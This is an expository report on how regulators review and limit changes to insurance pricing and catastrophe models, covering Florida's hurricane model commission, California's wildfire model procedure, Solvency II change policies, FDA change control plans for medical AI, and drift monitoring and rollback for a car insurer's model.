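The rate increases continued long after 2000. InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi* reports that Genworth and MetLife each asked Virginia for 17 increases between 2016 and 2022, though one insurer's requests may cover several different policies. It also reports that the state had approved 149 increases across all insurers since 2014. The consulting firm Milliman was still tracking the industry's increases in its *Long-term care rate increase survey* (2025), the third since 2016.

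### Why the reviews did not prevent it

Most states originally required long-term care insurers to expect to spend at least 60% of lifetime premiums on claims. This rule protected customers from overpaying for their cover, but it did not prevent premiums from being set too low. A policy expected to pay $120 in claims for every $100 of premium would have met the requirement.

Professional standards also allowed the error. ASOP No. 18, the US standard for long-term care insurance, tells actuaries to use other sources, such as public data or the insurer's older policies, when claims data are scarce. An actuary could follow this rule and still use data from people who behaved differently from the insurer's customers.

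In 2000 the NAIC adopted a model regulation on "rate stability", which states took up over the next five to ten years. It required actuaries to certify that premiums could withstand moderately adverse experience. In practice, they added a margin of 5% to 10%, which was far too small to cover claims 43% higher than assumed, even before counting the errors in the lapse and investment return assumptions.

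Insurers could have foreseen some of the error from the amount of data they had. Eaton's study estimated how uncertain each assumption would have looked when insurers made it. For claim costs in 2000, the standard deviation was 31%, so an overshoot of 43% was not extraordinary. A reviewer who checked how many claims supported the estimate could have seen that a 10% margin was too small.

The lapse assumption had a different problem because insurers had borrowed rates similar to those for annuities. The study's settings for 2000 imply a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points around the 2.8% lapse rate. By 2014 insurers assumed 0.7%, more than five standard deviations lower, and ordinary sampling error would almost never produce a gap that large. More data on annuities would not have helped, but a reviewer could have questioned the comparison with annuities before anyone filed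 a claim.

The fall in interest rates was a real change in conditions that no check of the original calculations could have predicted, but a reviewer could have asked what would happen to the policies if rates fell. The three errors therefore needed different remedies: a wider margin for scarce data, a challenge to the borrowed lapse rates and a stress test for interest rates.

Because insurers used similar sources, they made similar mistakes. Eaton compares a 40% chance of a premium increase to a 40% chance of rain, because rain affects every house in a neighbourhood. An independent reviewer who judged one insurer's lapse rate by the industry average would probably have approved it.

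### Finding an error and correcting it

Lapses give an early warning because customers are most likely to cancel in a policy's first years. By 2007 insurers had cut their assumed long-run lapse rate for new policies from 2.8% to 1.1%. Repricing old policies was harder. Insurers had to renew them and could raise premiums only for a whole class of customers, and states reviewed the increases separately. Some states took a long time or approved smaller increases than insurers had requested.

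Delaying a premium increase makes it larger. Suppose an insurer needs a 30% premium increase from customers who will pay for another 20 years. If it waits ten years, it needs about 60% over the remaining ten, ignoring interest and customers who leave. The Academy says partial approvals can have this effect, so that customers eventually pay more than the insurer first requested.

Regulators still had good reason to resist premium increases. Customers had bought the policies for financial security, and many had already paid for years. Under the later rules, at least 85% of the extra premium had to go to claims, which limited how much an insurer could gain from its own mistake. Insurers could let customers avoid an increase by accepting smaller benefits, but healthier customers might be more likely to do so, which would leave the insurer with less premium for much the same claims.

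Eaton estimated that policies priced in 2014 had a 10% chance of needing a premium increase, compared with 40% for those priced in 2000. Insurers did have about 70 times as much claims data for the oldest customers, and lapse rates had little further to fall. But one aim of the study was to win back sales agents' trust, and its model left out interest rates and lasting changes in health. The estimate suggests that insurers had corrected their earlier mistakes, though it is weaker evidence that they would avoid new ones.

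### Car damage and other short-delay lines

Defenders of actuarial practice can fairly say that long-term care is an unusually hard case, because the product was new, the first claims were decades away and several assumptions failed together. The reserve tests also concentrated on difficult lines of business. Shapland left out the lines that settle fastest because insurers do not report ten years of data for them.

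That reply helps explain the errors, but it is less convincing as an excuse for the actuaries' confidence, because they knew in the 1990s that they had few claims from very old policyholders. They could have used wider margins or told customers plainly to expect increases. The Academy argues that insurers would not have offered the cover at all without the right to raise premiums, which would mean that premium increases were part of the product from the start.

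Errors in car-damage insurance do much less harm because the insurer can correct them sooner. Suppose the car insurer with 100,000 policies launches a model that predicts 10% too few claims. By testing the model on all current policies, the insurer can reliably detect the error in about two months. If a new filing takes another three months, the insurer will have underpriced about 42,000 policies by about $17 each. That would cost about $720,000, or 2.7% of a year's premiums, and the last of those policies would expire 17 months after the launch.

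A shorter delay does not make the forecasts more accurate. In Meyers's tests on payments, the bootstrap did worst in personal car insurance, where its departure was 44.9 points and the limit for a single line was 19.2. Those were liability claims, which take longer to settle than vehicle damage. The insurer can still reprice the cover at the next renewal, while a long-term care insurer has to keep customers whose policies it underpriced in 2000 for as long as they pay their premiums.

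## How Florida and California review new versions of catastrophe models

A home insurer that has underpriced hurricanes may learn of it only when one storm produces more claims than it can pay.

Until the early 1990s, home insurers mostly priced hurricane cover from averages of past claims. Florida had seen few severe storms for decades while many houses were built along its coast, so those averages were far too low. Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion, and several failed. Within hours of landfall, Applied Insurance Research, a small firm now part of Verisk, used a computer simulation to estimate that losses could exceed $13 billion. Insurers began to rely on such simulations, which most bought from specialist vendors.

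### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model works in four stages. First, it generates thousands of simulated storms whose frequency, track and strength resemble those in the historical record. For each storm, it calculates the hazard, such as the peak wind speed at each insured address. It then estimates the damage this wind would do to the building there, based on the building's type. Finally, it applies the deductible and policy limit to find what the insurer would pay.

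This invented example covers a $300,000 house with a $6,000 deductible:

| Simulated storm | Chance per year | Wind at the house | Damage | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 80 mph | $3,000 | $0 |
| B | 1% | 110 mph | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| C | 0.2% | 150 mph | $180,000 | $174,000 |

Multiplying each payment by its probability and adding the results gives an average loss of $588 a year. Modellers usually express this as a loss cost, here $1.96 per $1,000 of cover. They also calculate the probable maximum loss, which is the loss an insurer should expect to exceed only once in, say, 100 years.

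Simulating more storms reduces the random error in these figures, but it adds no information about real hurricanes. The estimates still depend on about a century of weather records and a much shorter record of insurance claims.

A new version can therefore change prices a lot. For example, if the vendor decides that winds weaken more slowly over land than it had thought, the modeled damage from storm B might rise from $30,000 to $45,000. The average loss for the same house would then rise 26%, to $738 a year.

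RMS, now part of Moody's, made such a change in version 11 of its US hurricane model, released in 2011, based on new evidence about how storms weaken inland and new claims data from hurricanes such as Ike in 2008. Many insurers' estimated losses rose sharply, especially for inland property, even though what they insured had not changed.

The insurer's actuary has difficulty judging such a revision because the vendor owns the code and the evidence for the change comes from meteorology and engineering. ASOP No. 38 governs how actuaries rely on these models but does not give them access to the code. Florida responded by setting up a public body to examine each model for everyone who uses it.

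### Florida's full review

The Florida Legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. One of its purposes, under section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, was to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" over the new models. Insurers filing home insurance rates in Florida must use methods the commission has accepted and may not adjust an accepted model's results.

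The current rules are in the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). They contain 38 standards:

| Discipline | Standards | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Qualifications of the vendor's staff |
| Meteorology | 6 | The structure of a hurricane's winds |
| Statistics | 6 | Replication of known hurricane losses |
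| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and their contents |
| Actuarial | 8 | Deductibles and policy limits |
| Computing | 10 | Maintenance and revision of the model |

The commission revises the standards every odd-numbered year. The edition it adopted on October 28, 2025, has three new standards and 31 with significant revisions. One new standard requires vendors to document their use of AI, including the data, the training procedure and the measures of effectiveness. Another covers AI-based software engineering.

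A review begins with the vendor's written submission, which explains how the model meets each standard. Named experts in each discipline certify the submission. The vendor runs the model on a common set of Florida property data and reports how much statewide loss costs have changed since the last accepted version, both in total and for each changed component, with maps by county. In the example above, a reviewer could see that the whole 26% came from the wind calculation.

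The commission's Professional Team then visits the vendor. The team consists of contracted meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists, and had 11 members in the 2025 report. Its members read code and data, including trade secrets, and watch the model run live so that the vendor cannot recalibrate it just to produce attractive results for the submission. The team may tell the vendor that the model fails a standard, but not how to fix it.

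Team members must confirm before leaving that they have deleted all of the vendor's trade-secret material from their computers. The vendor checks their handwritten notes and can remove pages, which the commission's staff keep in a sealed envelope.

The commission discusses trade secrets in a closed meeting and votes in public. A model needs a majority vote on every standard, so failing one is enough for rejection. The vendor can appeal within 30 days.

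In the last full cycle, the commission adopted its 2023 standards in October of that year. The team visited Moody's from March 3 to 6, 2025, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* on Moody's (2025). The commission accepted the model on June 12, nearly 20 months after adopting the standards. Verisk's review took place from March 24 to 27 and on April 3, and the commission accepted its model on the same day as Moody's. The team visited Florida International University, which runs a public hurricane model, from May 27 to 29, and the commission accepted that model two weeks later.

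*Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026), published by the commission, lists models from six organisations that are accepted until November 1, 2027. Insurers can use them in filings for another 120 days, until the end of February 2028. For the next review cycle, vendors had to notify the commission by the start of November 2026. Site visits run from January to April 2027, and the commission plans to vote between May and July. Acceptance under the new standards will expire on November 1, 2029.

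### Changes between full reviews

Acceptance covers one version of a model. If a vendor discovers that the model its clients use differs from the accepted one, it must tell the commission without delay and run both versions on the same data. The response depends on how much the results differ:

| Type | Difference in results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | The vendor documents the cause and acceptance continues |
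| II | Loss costs differ by no more than 1% in any ZIP code, and probable maximum losses keep the same first three digits after rounding | The vendor has 14 days to revise the model, and the commission votes on the revised version |
| III | Anything larger | The commission suspends acceptance at once and withdraws it if the vendor does not correct the model within 60 days |

For a ZIP code with a loss cost of $2.00, a corrected figure of $2.01 would be a Type II difference and $2.05 would be Type III. Because these thresholds apply only to the change in results, a model could be suspended over one mistyped number but not over a complete code rewrite that gave identical results.

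Under a separate process for planned updates, a vendor can release a new model version between reviews if Florida's loss costs and probable maximum losses stay the same. It can also update the software platform that runs the model. Four of the vendor's professionals, including an actuary and a statistician, certify that they have tested the update and found no effect on the accepted Florida model. Insurers may use a new platform for up to 60 days before the commission's chair replies.

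Between June 2025 and August 2026, the commission accepted 12 sets of platform updates from Moody's through this route, while the hurricane model remained at version 25.0, build 2450. In nine of the commission's letters to Moody's from 2025 and 2026, the acting chair replied five to 21 days after the request, with a median of eight days. The acting chair consulted two members of the Professional Team before each of these replies.

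The check is quick because it relies on the vendor's own tests. The vendor has to compare the old and new results, but it sends the comparisons only if the chair asks. As a safeguard, each letter compares the new platform with an original one from the full review, so small changes should not add up unnoticed.

Florida's rules provide no quick route for an update that changes a model's loss estimates for the state, except for ZIP code updates and changes that keep a vendor's flood and hurricane models consistent, so other improvements usually have to wait. If a vendor found better evidence on inland winds today, it would already have missed the November 2026 deadline. Under the usual two-year pattern, insurers could not use the improved version in Florida rate filings until 2029.

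### California's pre-application procedure

California had long required home insurers to base the catastrophe part of their rates on past losses. In December 2024 it adopted rules allowing them to use wildfire simulation models. Under a new procedure, the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, an official called the Model Advisor lists the information that an insurer must include in any rate application that relies on a particular model.

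The Model Advisor does not decide whether the model is reliable. That question comes up later, when an insurer applies to change its rates. Many insurers can use the same list, so they do not have to argue separately over what to disclose.

Either the insurance department or an outside petitioner can start the procedure. Consumer groups can take part, question the vendor's experts and claim their costs from an insurer that later relies on the result. The vendor may decline to take part, but it must still answer subpoenas. If someone outside the department starts the procedure and every step takes its full time, the timetable is:

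| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| Rule on the petition to start | 10 |
| Announce the procedure | 3 |
| Receive requests to take part | 5 |
| Rule on those requests | 10 |
| Begin the procedure | 5 |
| Agree or propose confidentiality terms | 15 |
| Issue a confidentiality order | 10 |
| Gather evidence and close the record | 90 |
| Issue the list | 15 |
| **Total** | **163** |

That is nearly eight months, and the Model Advisor can extend the evidence stage for good cause. Three wildfire models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, completed the procedure in the summer of 2025, within nine months of the rule taking effect.

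The list is valid for four years unless the vendor "substantively" changes the model. After such a change, anyone can start a new procedure limited to whether and how the list should change. This narrower review suits updates because the parties don't have to reopen everything they settled the first time. But the regulation doesn't define "substantively" or require the vendor to announce a change. Consumer Watchdog (2024), a California advocacy group, raised both problems in its comments on the draft. Florida's rules address them through the duty to notify and the numerical thresholds.

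### How well the models perform

Comparisons with real events give some support to the models. Applied Insurance Research's estimate for Hurricane Andrew was close to the final cost. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Moody's estimated insured losses of $20 billion to $30 billion, and CoreLogic, now Cotality, estimated $35 billion to $45 billion. Later estimates of the actual cost were around $40 billion, which is within CoreLogic's range and well above Moody's.

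These estimates test only part of a model, because after a storm or fire the vendor knows where it went and has to estimate only the damage and the insured cost. The price of a policy also depends on how often such events occur, and one event is almost no evidence of that.

Consumer Watchdog cites a 2022 study of Florida's public model that compared its estimates for past storms with insurers' claims. Actual losses were higher than the estimates in 51% of cases and lower in 49%. This suggests that the model does not consistently estimate too high or too low, but it does not show how large the errors were, since a model that was always wrong by half could produce the same split.

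Disagreement between models is easier to measure because it does not require waiting for a disaster. Florida has every vendor run the same property data and publishes the final submissions, so the models can be compared. Consumer Watchdog quotes Dag Lohmann, a former head of model development at RMS, as saying that several wildfire models could fit the historical data reasonably well and still differ by a factor of two or three in their average annual losses. It also cites a comparison in which two wildfire models, run for 128 places in California, agreed only 12% of the time on how much the risk would grow.

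That comparison covered climate-risk forecasts for single locations, and neither model had gone through Florida's hurricane review. Errors at single addresses may partly cancel out across an insurer's whole business, so 12% is a poor guide to how much two accepted hurricane models would disagree about a statewide loss. Lohmann's point is more worrying because it concerns totals, and the disagreement remained despite a good fit to past data.

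Some insurers combine models whose estimates disagree. Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025) describes a committee's proposal for estimating the 1-in-50-year loss of the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures coastal property. Of four models' estimates, the highest and lowest would each get 20% weight and the other two 30% each.

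Combining models also reduces the effect of a new version. Suppose the four estimates are $3.0 billion, $3.6 billion, $4.0 billion and $5.0 billion, and their weighted result is $3.88 billion. If a new version raises the third estimate to $5.5 billion, the weighted result rises 10%, to $4.28 billion. For an insurer that used only that vendor's model, the estimate would rise 38%. A 2023 Florida law also lets insurers average accepted models, as Insurance Journal reported.

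### Secrecy, influence and disagreement

Consumer Watchdog objects to California's procedure mainly because most of the evidence stays secret. A consumer group might find a serious flaw while the Model Advisor was deciding what to disclose, and then be unable to mention it when an insurer used the model to raise rates. Consumer Watchdog argues that this secrecy breaks a California law requiring public access to information about rates. Vendors reply that competitors could copy their work if it were disclosed, and Moody's RMS told the state that it would not release its source code.

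Florida has a better compromise, since independent experts see the secret material and publish a report on what they reviewed. The public still has to trust those experts, but it doesn't have to rely on the vendor alone. Florida also funds a public model, which must go through the same process and meet the same standards as private models (Florida Statutes, section 627.06281). Consumer Watchdog wants California to build a public model too.

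Critics can also question the commission's membership, though a lack of expertise is a more obvious problem at present than industry control. The 12 seats include one for an insurance company's actuary, one for the head of the state-backed insurer Citizens and one for the state's consumer advocate. The 2025 report lists the insurance company's seat as vacant, along with the seats for experts in statistics, meteorology, computing and insurance finance. The commission's marked-up comparison with its 2023 report shows that a statistician and a finance expert served in 2023.

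The five seats were already vacant on June 26, 2025, two weeks after the commission accepted the current models, and were still vacant in May 2026. The Professional Team covers the missing scientific disciplines, but its job is to verify compliance, not to judge whether a model is appropriate. The commission's members make that judgement, and they now have less expertise of their own for questioning the team or the vendor.

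The third objection is that the commission accepts models without determining which one is right. It reviews each model separately and defines "accurate" as meeting the standards, adding that this cannot necessarily mean a model "conforms exactly to known facts". Two models could therefore both be accurate in this sense but give very different prices for the same house, and an insurer could choose the one that supported the higher rate.

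Regulators have good reason not to force the models to agree, because several answers may be reasonable when evidence is scarce, and a single official answer would hide that uncertainty. Long-term care insurers also showed the danger of everyone relying on similar assumptions. But regulators could ask an insurer to show what the other accepted models predict for its policies. This would expose insurers that choose a model for its convenient results, without banning any model.

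### What depends on a slow release cycle

The Professional Team could not make a site visit for every version if vendors submitted new ones monthly. With six vendors and four-day visits, the team would spend 288 working days a year on site, more than a normal working year. The public votes and the written responses to all 38 standards would be just as hard to repeat every month. This much scrutiny is feasible for hurricane models because vendors submit them for full review every two years.

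Other parts of Florida's system would work however often a model is updated. A vendor can run every version on the same reference data, report the effect of each change and notify the regulator when results change by more than a set amount. Software could do much of this automatically. Numerical thresholds are especially useful for frequent updates, because the vendor and regulator don't have to argue over whether each change is "substantive".

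Florida quickly accepted 12 sets of updates from Moody's in 14 months because the hurricane model inside the software stayed the same. A model retrained every month would produce different losses each time, so it could not use this fast route. In California, the vendor of such a model would already have replaced the version under review seven or eight times by the time an eight-month procedure produced its list of required information.

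## Change categories, drift monitoring and rollback between full reviews

A regulator that cannot review every new version of a model can approve a rule for changing it and let the insurer make any change the rule allows. Florida does this only for updates that don't change a hurricane model's loss estimates. European supervisors let insurers make changes that alter the results, up to a limit.

### The change policy under Solvency II

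Solvency II is the EU's set of rules on insurers' financial strength. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that only one in 200 should be worse. The insurer can calculate this requirement with a standard formula or, if the supervisor approves, with its own internal model.

Under Article 115, which appears in EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, the supervisor approves a change policy along with the model. EIOPA is the EU's insurance authority. The policy divides changes into major and minor, and the insurer may then change the model as follows:

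| Change | Does the supervisor approve it first? |
|---|---|
| Minor change that follows the policy | No, but the insurer reports it at least quarterly |
| Major change | Yes |
| Combination of minor changes that counts as major | Yes |
| New risk or business unit in the model | Yes, outside the change policy |
| Change to the policy itself | Yes |

Because of the last row, an insurer cannot avoid a review by raising its own threshold.

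Solvency II has each insurer propose its own definition of a major change instead of setting a size threshold. EIOPA's *Guidelines on the use of internal models* advise against relying only on the effect on required capital. A new method for modelling storms might produce the same required capital as the old one this year, but a very different figure after the insurer sells more policies on the coast. Florida's numerical thresholds would miss a change like that. The UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), suggests that a fundamental change of method could count as major whatever its effect on capital.

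Insurers have found thresholds hard to justify. In 2014, before Solvency II took effect, the Dutch central bank (DNB) reported in its *Guidance for Model Changes under Solvency II* that insurers' draft policies used a wide variety of thresholds and that none of the insurers had explained theirs. DNB suggested a dry run, in which the insurer tries out a threshold and discusses with the supervisor whether it identifies the right changes.

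DNB also dealt with the case closest to a monthly refresh, in which an insurer regularly re-estimates many of an internal model's parameters. Treating each new value as a model change would be a heavy burden, so DNB instead approved the updating process, including its frequency, methods and limits. New values produced by that process do not count as model changes, but any alteration to the process does. DNB added that insurers should not apply the process blindly, because unexpected data can make the estimation method unsuitable.

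This guidance was never binding. EIOPA's guidelines say only that insurers should consider parameter updates as a potential source of model changes, which allows the Dutch approach but doesn't require it.

When a change has a material effect, Article 246 of the detailed rules also requires the insurer to record the model's output before and after the change, at the same valuation date (Better Regulation's *Changes to the internal model* reproduces the text). Using one date separates the effect of the new model from that of new business.

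The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) revises Solvency II but leaves Article 115 unchanged. It applies from January 30, 2027, and will also require insurers with internal models to give supervisors an estimate from the standard formula every two years.

The UK kept the same structure after it left the EU. Insurers send the PRA a quarterly summary of major and minor changes, and the PRA (2024) uses the same approval process for a single major change as for an accumulation of minor ones. It expects no more than one application a year in most circumstances, according to Life Insurance International, so insurers may have to hold major changes and submit them together. An insurer that finds a serious fault just after applying would have a reason to delay correcting it, although EIOPA's guidelines require insurers to justify any delay in making a needed change.

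### How small changes add up

Suppose an insurer's policy defines a major change as one that moves required capital by more than 5%. The insurer updates the model every month, and each update raises the requirement by 0.9%. No single update comes near the threshold, but after a year the requirement has risen by 1.009¹² − 1, or 11.4%.

| How the insurer counts | After 5 updates | After 6 updates | After 12 updates |
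|---|---|---|---|
| Each update separately | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Difference from the last approved version | 4.6% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
| Sum of the absolute changes | 4.5% | 5.4% | 10.8% |

Either cumulative method would stop the sixth update. Under EIOPA's guidelines, insurers measure changes against the last approved model unless the supervisor agrees otherwise. The PRA suggests adding up the absolute values of changes, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out unless the insurer justifies offsetting them.

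The two methods give very different results when changes go in opposite directions. If the updates alternated between +0.9% and −0.9%, the requirement would end the year almost where it began, but the absolute changes would add up to 10.8%. The higher figure can be more useful because changes that cancel out in the total can still matter. If the model's estimate rises by 4% for storms and falls by 4% for bad debts, the total stays the same, but its estimates for both risks have changed, and the balance between them may shift next year.

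Adding absolute values also adds up random fluctuations. Suppose the car insurer with 100,000 policies refits its pricing model each month on the latest 36 months of claims, about 15,000 in all. Replacing the oldest month with the newest moves the overall claim level by about 0.2% through chance alone, and a year of such movements adds up to roughly 2%. For a group of customers with only 750 claims, the sum would be about 8%, enough to exceed a 5% limit even if nothing real had changed. Comparing the new version directly with the approved one is therefore better for small groups.

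The date from which changes are counted also matters. The PRA describes resetting the count each year as a reasonable starting point. An insurer that lowered its capital requirement by 4% every year could then stay below a 5% threshold indefinitely, and after five years its requirement would be 18% lower. Under EIOPA's reference point, the same insurer would need approval in the second year.

The PRA can also catch a slow decline by comparing the internal model's result with outside measures such as the standard formula and premium income, as it describes in *Solvency II* (2025), its statement on model drift. The PRA uses "model drift" for any process that makes required capital reflect an insurer's risks less well, including the insurer's own changes. If the internal model gave 80% of the standard formula's figure at approval and gives 70% three years later, the PRA can ask why. The drop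 may have an innocent explanation, because the standard formula fits some insurers badly.

The PRA worries mainly about insurers choosing which faults to fix. Chris Moulder, then its director of general insurance, warned that some would concentrate on the parts of a model that were too cautious, so that capital requirements would fall, as the law firm Cooley reported. If a validator finds ten errors, five that each overstate required capital by 1% and five that each understate it by 1%, an insurer that corrects only the overstatements cuts its requirement by about 5%. Each correction improves the model and would pass any fair test. To detect the pattern, a supervisor would also have to ask for a list of known errors that the insurer has not fixed.

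### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, and it has a similar problem with devices whose software improves through retraining. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

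FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which the table translates into car insurance:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | What the car insurer might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans | Monthly re-estimates of the age and marriage coefficients |
| Modification protocol | Its methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates | The claims it will use, its code, its tests and its release steps |
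| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Which customers could pay more, and by how much |

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a paper from a surgeons' society, points out that the manufacturer needs to set the protocol's acceptance criteria in advance. Otherwise the manufacturer could decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

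The FDA issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance is not binding and that the exemption covers only the changes in the plan. Other significant changes can still require a new application. A manufacturer with a plan for retraining software that examines skin lesions, for example, could not rely on that plan to start selling the software for eye disease.

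The main weakness of such plans is that manufacturers have to foresee their changes. The EU has proposed adopting the same mechanism for medical devices, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict what they will want to change. The EU's AI Act already has a similar exception, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. The level of detail matters because a plan to "improve the model" would cover almost anything, and one that listed every new setting would be out of date by the first update.

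*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a manufacturer can do under a plan. It describes an update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for signs of a scarring lung disease. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing capacity, and combines the original model with a new one.

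The plan required the update to meet the same targets as the original: detecting more than 30% of patients who had the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those who did not. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure, after allowing for chance. Both versions analysed the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range) |
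|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 83 with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Cleared, of 217 without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed. The ranges include zero, so the study is good evidence that the new version is not much worse and weak evidence that it is better.

Ten points is a large margin when the original detects only 41% of cases. The fixed targets prevent several small losses from passing in a row, which could happen if each update only had to match the one before. If the manufacturer applied the 30% target to all 83 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version would have to detect about 33 of them, only one fewer than the original did.

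The study has limits as a model for other industries. It came from the device's manufacturer and reused patient data from the original authorisation, with records dating from 2005 to 2018. Like any old hold-out data, these records can show whether an update broke something but not how either version performs on today's patients, and they would become less reliable as a test with repeated use.

Solvency II limits how far the results may move, while the FDA's plans limit what the developer may change and require each new version to pass a test. A rule for pricing models needs both kinds of limit, because re-estimating the marriage coefficient, for example, might be a permitted change that passes every accuracy test but still raises some premiums by 15%.

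### Monitoring a version after release

A change rule covers only the insurer's own changes to the model, not changes in the outside world. A March 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST on monitoring AI systems in use found no widely accepted standards for what to measure, so each insurer has to choose its own measures and limits (summarised by Dale Hall, Society of Actuaries Research Institute, 2026).

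Changes in the inputs are the quickest to detect because the insurer does not have to wait for claims. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable into bins and compares each bin's share of current policies, a, with its share in the training data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose half the drivers in the training data were under 30, but 60% of current drivers are. The population stability index is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04. Analysts usually investigate a variable when its index reaches 0.1, so this shift would not raise an alert.

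The index measures only the mix of customers, so it can stay at zero while the model fails. In this invented example, the model predicts a yearly claim rate of 7% for drivers under 30 and 3% for everyone else:

| 100,000 policies | PSI for age | Predicted claims | Actual claims | Actual-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| Young drivers rise from 50% to 60% | 0.04 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 1.00 |
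| Young drivers' claim rate rises from 7% to 9% | 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1.20 |

The model handles the change that the index detects well, because it already charges young drivers more. The index misses the change in the last row, which would cost the insurer a fifth more in claims than expected.

The 0.1 threshold also does not depend on sample size. With ten bins and only 50 new policies, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. With the 8,333 policies that the car insurer renews each month, chance produces only about 0.001, so a much lower threshold would be reasonable.

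The insurer has to compare predictions with claims to catch the failure in the last row, because tests of how well a model ranks customers can miss it. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed their performance for nine years. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk.

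While it waits for claims, the insurer can run a **challenger model**, a second model that receives the same inputs but does not set prices. If the two models' predictions usually differ by 4% and the gap grows to 9%, the insurer knows within a day that something has changed, though not which model is wrong. A challenger that relies on the same data and assumptions may share the live model's errors, as the long-term care insurers' models did. If the challenger predicts later claims better, it could replace the live model, but that would be a rebuild and need a full review.

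**Staged release** applies a new version to only some customers at first. For the car insurer, 5% of one month's renewals would be about 417 policies. These would produce about 21 claims in a year, far too few to judge the new version's accuracy. But if a software fault mispriced 2% of policies, the 417 would almost certainly include some of them, and staff could find the fault by checking each price.

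In the US, staged release could conflict with rating law, because two customers with the same risk profile would pay different prices on the same day. A safer approach is to run the new version on every renewal for a week without charging the prices it calculates. Staff can then check those prices, but they will not learn how customers respond to them.

The insurer should decide in advance what would make it stop using a version and who can give the order, because someone who has just spent a month on an update may be slow to admit that it is faulty. Limits that trigger a stop work best for measures that respond quickly to a fault, such as the share of missing data or the number of premiums that change by more than 20%.

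If an insurer stops using a new version of a model, it needs an earlier version to return to. This **rollback** requires the old version, compatible software and all the inputs the old version used. Fibresolve's maker kept the first version running because the second needs a measurement of breathing capacity, which 29 of the 300 patients lacked. Routine use also shows that the first version still works.

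An insurer can restore its old formula in minutes, but it usually cannot reprice the annual policies it has already sold. After a faulty month, the car insurer would be left with about 8,333 policies sold that month. Going back to old prices may also count as a rate change, so the insurer should have the regulator approve the fallback together with the new version. Rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If young drivers have become more dangerous, the old version will underprice them too.

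### Does frequent retraining help?

Published studies do not support a general rule that more frequent retraining is better. The Zanotti study mentioned earlier found that less frequent retraining preserved accuracy. It tested ten machine-learning and deep-learning models on two large sets of retail sales data, with schedules ranging from continuous updating to no retraining. However, retailers learn their sales within days, and the forecasts did not affect which shop customers chose.

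Retraining can do harm when users act on a model's predictions. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. When a model flags a patient as at risk of dying, doctors intervene and some of those patients survive. The retrained model then underestimates how dangerous the warning signs are. With the share of deaths detected held at 90%, the model's specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining, depending on how often doctors followed its advice and how well their treatment worked.

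Insurers get less feedback on prices that are too high than on prices that are too low. When a price is too low, many customers buy the policy and the insurer soon sees the mistake in their claims. Overpriced customers go elsewhere, so the insurer never gets the claims data that would have corrected the price, and retraining the model more often cannot recover it.

Frequent updates helped the developer in the second simulation by Feng and colleagues, but the simulation was designed so that most of the updates were good, which may not be true of an insurer's updates.

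A rough calculation shows when monthly refreshes are worthwhile for the car insurer. Suppose it always uses the latest 36 months of claims. A model refreshed once a year is on average 5.5 months more out of date than one refreshed monthly. If claim costs drift by 0.2% a month, this adds an average error of 1.1%, which is not much more than the 0.8% error from having only 15,000 claims. If they drift by 1% a month, it adds an average of 5.5%, and monthly refreshes are clearly better.

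An insurer can refresh its model more often without fitting each version to less data. If it used only the latest month's claims, its prices would fluctuate even in a stable market.

### A protocol for a monthly refresh

The following hypothetical protocol combines these methods for the car insurer's GLM. A state would first have to allow the insurer to change prices under an approved rule. A partial precedent is New York's rule that insurers may use revised credit-scoring models before filing them.

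The state first reviews one version in full, and that version becomes the reference version. Each month, the insurer may re-estimate the coefficients on the latest 36 months of claims, using the same variables, data sources and code. Coefficients for groups with fewer than 750 claims stay at their reviewed values, because re-estimating them would mostly add noise. A "large group" below has at least 5,000 claims in the 36 months.

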